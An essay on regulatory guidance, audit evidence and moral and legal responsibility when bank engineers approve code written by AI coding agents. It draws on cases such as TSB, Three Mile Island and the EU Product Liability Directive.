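Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), warns in its July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, that AI agents could deploy defective code into live systems by themselves. OSFI suggests that institutions validate AI-generated code before deployment and enforce approval checkpoints for high-risk actions. It also suggests giving each agent its own identity, with only the access it needs, because shared or inherited login details make it hard to tell who did what.

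These are measures that institutions "can consider", so a bank that chooses another method is not breaking a rule. The suggested validation covers only security vulnerabilities and breaches of secure-coding rules, so code that wrongly refunds the fee on cancelled transfers could pass. OSFI does not specify who should approve a high-risk action or what that person should know.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, concerns losses from faulty quantitative models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. The guidance, issued with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 version in April and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

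The ledger code would probably fall outside the guidance even without that footnote, because the definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules. But if an agent writes a program that estimates how many borrowers will default, that program is a statistical model and falls within the guidance, even though the agent does not. The bank should validate the program as it would any other model.

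The idea of "effective challenge" in SR 26-2 would suit code approval well. It means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. A junior developer who approves a senior colleague's agent-written change may lack all three. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance is not enforceable and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

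American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to work out the rules for AI agents themselves. More guidance may follow, since CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, which include RTS 6 and rules that can make senior managers personally liable. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Its 2021 technology risk guidelines already advise that no single person should be able to develop code, compile it and move it into live use. The 2021 guidelines are not law, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when assessing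 the firm's risk.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it requires or suggests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Binding | Executives certify the accounts and report on controls; no approver named for each change |
| US market access rule | Binding | The chief executive certifies a broker's trading controls every year |
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Binding | Designated people authorise deployments and review material changes |
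| DORA (EU) | Binding | Approval is independent of requesting and implementing the change |
| COSO | Voluntary | Different people configure an AI system and approve its output |
| OSFI | Suggestions | Validation of AI-generated code, and approval of high-risk actions |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Not enforceable | None for generative or agentic AI |

The binding rules in the table set no separate standard for AI-written code. They apply to a change regardless of who or what wrote it, so a bank cannot cite the lack of AI-specific rules to justify approving an agent's work less carefully.

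### What an auditor can learn from an approval record

An auditor who examines the refund change can establish that a named person with the authority to approve it did so before deployment, and that this person had not directed the agent. If the record identifies the exact version, she can also confirm that the bank deployed what the person approved. She can repeat these checks on other changes to see whether the control worked all year, but they do not establish that customers get the right refund.

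In a 2013 practice alert, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, warned that checking that a review was signed off provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. The PCAOB's standards rank an auditor's tests by the evidence they usually produce. Asking staff about a control produces the least, followed by watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again, which produces the most. For the refund change, inspecting documents might mean reading the reviewer's comments, and performing the control again would mean repeating the review or the tests.

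Records can sometimes show that a review did not happen. If someone approved a 10,000-line change ten minutes after the agent submitted it, they would have had to read at least 60,000 lines an hour to review it all, which is at least 120 times the fastest speed usually recommended. A three-day gap is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the reviewer may have opened the change only in the last ten minutes.

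A safety assessor looks at many of the same records but needs them to support a different conclusion.

| Question | Auditor of financial controls | Safety assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What is under examination? | Whether controls worked across many changes | Whether this product is safe enough to use |
| Who approved the change? | An authorised person, separate from the author | A competent person, with the independence that the safety level requires |
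| What did the reviewer check? | Enough to show that the review took place and was effective | Each required objective, with the problems found and how the team resolved them |
| Is the code right? | A separate test of the calculations that matter to the accounts | A trace from every requirement to the code and its tests |
| How large an error matters? | One that could make the accounts materially wrong | One that could contribute to an injury |

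The auditor's approach is reasonable for much financial software because the bank has other ways to catch mistakes. At the end of each day, it can compare the refunds it paid with the transfers that came back. If the amounts differ, staff can correct the accounts and repay customers before the bank publishes anything. An auditor can give weight to that comparison even if she finds a skipped approval, but a safety assessor has no equivalent check for a braking system.

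In some financial software, as in the braking system, an error can do its damage before a later check finds it. Knight's staff would have found four million unwanted trades in any end-of-day check, but by then the firm had already taken on the positions that cost it $460 million. A bank therefore has good reason to ask the safety assessor's questions before it deploys an order router or a system that sends irrevocable payments, including what each test shows and whether any old code can still run.

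## Who bears responsibility when an approved change fails

An approval record can show who approved a faulty change, but not whether that person deserves blame or should pay for the damage. Suppose a bank has promised that its app will retry failed payments from Monday. An AI agent's 10,000-line change reaches an engineer at noon on Friday, and her manager tells her the date can't move. Reading it carefully would take 33 hours, but she has four. She skims the code, sees that the agent's tests pass and approves the change.

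The reviewer misses that one edit makes the payment service delete a payment's reference after an hour, while another lets the app retry the payment for 24 hours, so a late retry can go through as a new payment. Over the next week, the bank charges 20,000 customers twice. The duplicate charges average €100 and total €2 million.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann separate three meanings of "responsible" with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison. If she drops it because a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, she causes her colleagues' deaths but does nothing wrong. If she drops it on purpose, she also deserves blame. Her job may also give her a duty to check the tubes for cracks, whether or not one breaks. They leave the law aside, so the table adds compensation as a fourth meaning.

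| Kind of responsibility | Question | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the failure | Whose acts or omissions led to it? | The agent, the developer who instructed it, the engineer, and the manager who held to the date |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Whose job was it to stop this? | The engineer had to review the change, and the manager had to make a proper review possible |
| Deserving blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | It depends on what each person knew and could do |
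| Owing compensation | Who must make good the loss? | The bank, to its customers |

The agent appears only in the first row. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that it would be absurd to blame a system that people's reactions cannot affect. The bank appears in the last row because, even if nobody was careless, EU payment rules generally require it to refund payments that customers did not authorise.

### When blame is fair

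Blame is usually fair only if a person had enough knowledge and control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, requires a person to know the particular facts surrounding an action and to be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, approaches the same conditions through the excuses of ignorance and compulsion. He accepts ignorance only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He also thinks officials who say they had no choice usually did have a choice, but between bad options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship.

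The engineer knew that she had skimmed code that moves money, so her ignorance of the clash between the two time limits excuses her only partly. She also had some control, since she could have refused or put a warning in writing, though doing so might have hurt her career. If she had been given two weeks and skimmed the code anyway, she would deserve much more blame. If she had told her manager how little she had read and he had ordered the release, most of the blame would be his.

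She could also argue that a colleague would have approved the change if she had refused. Thompson rejects this excuse because every colleague could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible.

### Three views on who should answer

Some organisations hold the person who submits or approves a change fully responsible for it. The Linux kernel's rules make the submitter fully responsible for AI-assisted patches, and Deutsche Bank holds developers responsible for the code they commit. Seemann expects courts to think similarly. He imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't imprison an AI model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release, though he warns that this person may be a scapegoat.

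If the approver is responsible, everyone knows in advance who must answer for a failure, and that person has a reason to check the change. But this assumes that the approver's knowledge and control grow with the amount of code, when they may shrink. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 developers at five companies about the future of review. Some expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code partly to protect their companies from lawsuits. The paper warns that developers may remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code, because AI tools also write it, find its defects and propose fixes.

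Others hold the organisation and its senior managers responsible. The bank chose the agent, the release date and the number of reviewers, so it had more control than the engineer. Its managers knew nothing about the two time limits, but Thompson argues that an executive is responsible even for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

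Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He wants named people to oversee how an organisation works and to be held responsible if they leave a known weakness in place. They need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to notice problems. At the bank, such a person might track how many lines of code reviewers approve per hour and have the power to delay releases.

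A third view is that the AI supplier should share responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is "ownership without liability", in which companies keep the rights to their software while avoiding responsibility for its faults. A supplier controls how its agent behaves and may know its common mistakes better than any customer does, but it doesn't know the bank's retry rules and can't stop the release. It would deserve much of the blame if it had hidden a known fault or told customers they needn't review the code, but much less for an ordinary mistake of a kind it had warned about.

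### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Matthias argued that for some machines nobody meets both conditions for blame. One of his examples is a lift system that keeps learning from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had altered its own settings since installation. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought it would widen when machines write programs, since the machines' creators would not know the exact code and could not check it for errors.

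This argument applies only partly to coding agents. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict, but the payment code it produces stays the same until someone changes it. People can read the code, test it and delay its release, so someone can have the control the lift's manufacturer lacked.

In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every result and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. This objection is too strong for coding agents, because a bank can still gain if an agent writes in an afternoon what would take an engineer months and the engineer then spends 33 hours checking it. But every hour of checking reduces the gain, so the bank has an incentive to cut the checking while still having the expert sign off.

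Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that learning machines did not create the problem, because bureaucracies and companies can also cause harm without anyone being clearly to blame. They describe three gaps besides the one in blame. People may be unable to explain their own decisions to one another, public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, and those who build or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. The engineer might accept her share of the blame and still be unable to explain why the service discards its record of a payment after an hour.

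Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible person in a large organisation "the problem of many hands". Lauwaert and Oimann stress that this problem differs from a responsibility gap. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

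The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the bank's failure is fragmented. The developer gave the agent loose instructions, the manager allowed four hours for a 33-hour job, and the engineer approved code she hadn't read properly. Investigators can separate these contributions if the bank has kept the agent's instructions and the review record.

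### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall wrongly on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Early news reports blamed human error, although managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

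Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and stopped warning of a stall, so whenever a pilot began to lower the nose correctly, the warning returned. Elish accepts that the pilots made serious errors, but she objects that the certification rules counted the autopilot as working properly as long as it gave the pilots a set time to take over. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could be said to have failed. An AI supplier could similarly argue that its agent worked as intended because a person had the chance to review the code.

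The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is her counterexample. A software error gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the public did not blame the technicians. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first one, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Someone who approves a code change is more exposed to blame, because their name is on the change and they seem to have had a chance to stop it.

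Elish studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and a few famous accidents are not enough to establish how often people are unfairly blamed. According to an article on AIhub, operators also do the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets credit for reliability. If the engineer had spotted the two time limits, the bank might have counted the release as another success for its agent.

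One of the accidents that Elish discusses led to a criminal case. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so there was reason to blame her, but no one else was criminally charged.

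### The TSB migration

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred correctly, but the platform began to fail almost immediately, disrupting online, mobile and telephone banking and affecting all 550 branches. TSB did not return to normal until December. According to the Bank of England, TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The case shows what a regulator expects of a person who vouches for software that others have built, although it did not involve AI.

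The regulators could also act against an individual under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the UK introduced for banks in 2016. Banks must assign certain responsibilities to named senior managers, whom the regulators must approve. A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure their part of the business follows the rules. They are not automatically to blame for every fault, but they remain responsible for work that is outsourced. Most other bank staff, probably including the engineer, have a more basic duty to act with skill and care.

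Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner. SABIS built the platform and would run it with the help of 85 subcontractors. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the assurances Abarca relied on. On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to him that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It reported that three of its four most critical subcontractors had confirmed their readiness, and the fourth did so on 10 April. Nearly all these statements came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests.

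On 17 April Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on his statement. The table lists what the regulator found he had failed to check, with a similar question for someone who approves an agent's work.

| What Abarca relied on | What he failed to check | Similar question about an agent's change |
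|---|---|---|
| SABIS's expectation that it would be ready | Whether it had since completed the outstanding work | Have all the tests run on this version? |
| The subcontractors' confirmations | Whether SABIS had examined them critically | Has anyone checked the evidence behind the AI reviewer's verdict? |
| SABIS's ability to deliver | Whether problems with services already moved to the platform called for a formal reassessment | Have the agent's earlier faults led to closer checks? |

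Abarca's case met both conditions for fair blame. He knew that work was outstanding, and he had almost two weeks after the letter arrived to ask for an update. He also had influence over the date of the move, which he had helped to postpone the year before. The regulator set his fine at 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

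Both Abarca and TSB paid penalties, and TSB's was far larger. A senior manager who lets AI agents write a bank's payment software might likewise have to show that they took reasonable steps, such as making sure reviewers had time to review the code.

### Negligence and the employer

In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, was careless and so caused their loss. Courts ask what a reasonably competent person would have done. A company might not escape liability by showing that its competitors also skim AI-written code. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most tugs at the time had none.

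An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work and is more likely than they are to be able to pay, so injured people usually sue the company. Under English law, the employer can try to recover the money from the employee, but this rarely happens. German courts limit what an employee owes according to how serious the fault was. An engineer who approved a faulty change is therefore more likely to be dismissed than to have to pay large damages.

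No published judgment yet appears to address who pays when a person approves faulty code from a coding agent. The nearest rulings concern other uses of software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where individual developers suffered. A US court sentenced one of the company's engineers to 40 months in prison in 2017, but he had knowingly helped to cheat emissions tests, so his case is a poor guide to how a court would treat an honest mistake in review.

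### What AI suppliers' terms leave to the customer

After refunding its customers, the bank might try to recover the €2 million from the agent's supplier. AI suppliers' standard business terms commonly provide the output "as is", make the customer responsible for checking it, and exclude lost profits. They often cap the supplier's liability at the previous 12 months' fees. If the bank had paid €300,000 in that period, it would bear at least €1.7 million of the loss, even if it proved that the supplier had broken the contract. Several suppliers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, but those promises do not cover a payment fault.

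Courts do not enforce every contractual limit on a software supplier's liability. In an English case from the 1990s, faulty software from ICL overstated the population of St Albans, so the council set a local tax too low. The contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000, but the High Court found the limit unreasonable and awarded about £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages without restoring the limit. A large bank with its own lawyers might find it harder to persuade a court that it needed protection from such a limit.

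### The EU Product Liability Directive

People injured by defective software will soon have a stronger claim in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said, following the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Member states put the rules into effect through national law. Germany's version covers apps, software and AI systems and lets consumers claim for lost data, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

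Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). An agent-written update could therefore bring an insulin pump sold in 2024 under the directive.

Suppose such an update doubles a patient's dose and puts her in hospital. She has to show that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A court can presume some of this in some situations, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that a competent engineer approved the update in good faith, and it cannot use its terms of sale to exclude the claim.

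The directive also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, so the patient could argue that the coding agent was defective. This would be harder than her claim against the pump maker, because the agent is not part of the pump and its supplier could reply that the pump maker decided to release the code. Courts have not yet settled the point.

The directive does much less for victims of financial software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers only damage to natural persons, so the bank could not claim. It also excludes purely financial loss, so the customers who paid twice could not claim either.

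### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or perform a safety function in certain regulated products. Once the rules on these systems take effect, providers will have to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

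The payment service is not an AI system merely because an AI wrote it. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, whereas the payment service follows fixed instructions. One of the Act's recitals could be read to support the opposite view, because it excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and an agent defined some of the service's rules. That argument is weak because the definition depends on how a system works.

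The coding agent is an AI system, but software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the agent helps build an AI model that scores loan applicants, the oversight duty applies to that model, just as it would if people had written all its code. The duty does not require anyone to review the agent's edits line by line.

### What an approver needs

Before the bank asks the engineer to approve a change, it owes her what she needs to meet the two conditions for fair blame. To know enough, she needs evidence about the software, the competence to judge it and time to examine it. To have control, she needs the power to refuse.

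| What she needs | How the bank can check | Who shares the blame if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the hours available with the work the review requires | The manager who set the deadline |
| Competence | Confirm that she understands payment retries and what a fault could do | Whoever chose her as the reviewer |
| Evidence | Give her results from independent tests of the exact version | Whoever asked for approval without them |
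| Power to refuse | Confirm that engineers have blocked releases without suffering for it | The senior managers who run the process |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. The typical developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues spent about three hours a week reviewing code. At 300 lines an hour, she would review 900 lines a week, so the bank's change would take her 11 weeks. If the bank wants the change by Monday, it has to assign more reviewers, rely on other evidence or openly accept that people will not read most of the code.

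The power to refuse is harder to confirm, because engineers may have a formal right to refuse that they can't use in practice. If they have approved all of the last 500 changes, the agent may be unusually good, or the engineers may feel unable to say no. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping people at key decision points in AI-assisted review to preserve judgment and accountability, but this works only if those people can stop a change.

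An approver could misuse these conditions by signing everything and complaining about the deadline after a failure, so she has to raise any concerns when she makes the decision. The engineer could have refused, or written that she had read the retry code but not the code that stores payment references, and left the decision to someone with the authority to accept that risk. By approving without comment, she let others rely on a review she knew was incomplete, and she deserves some blame for that even though the deadline was unreasonable. If she had objected in writing and her manager had overruled her, the record would show that he made the decision.
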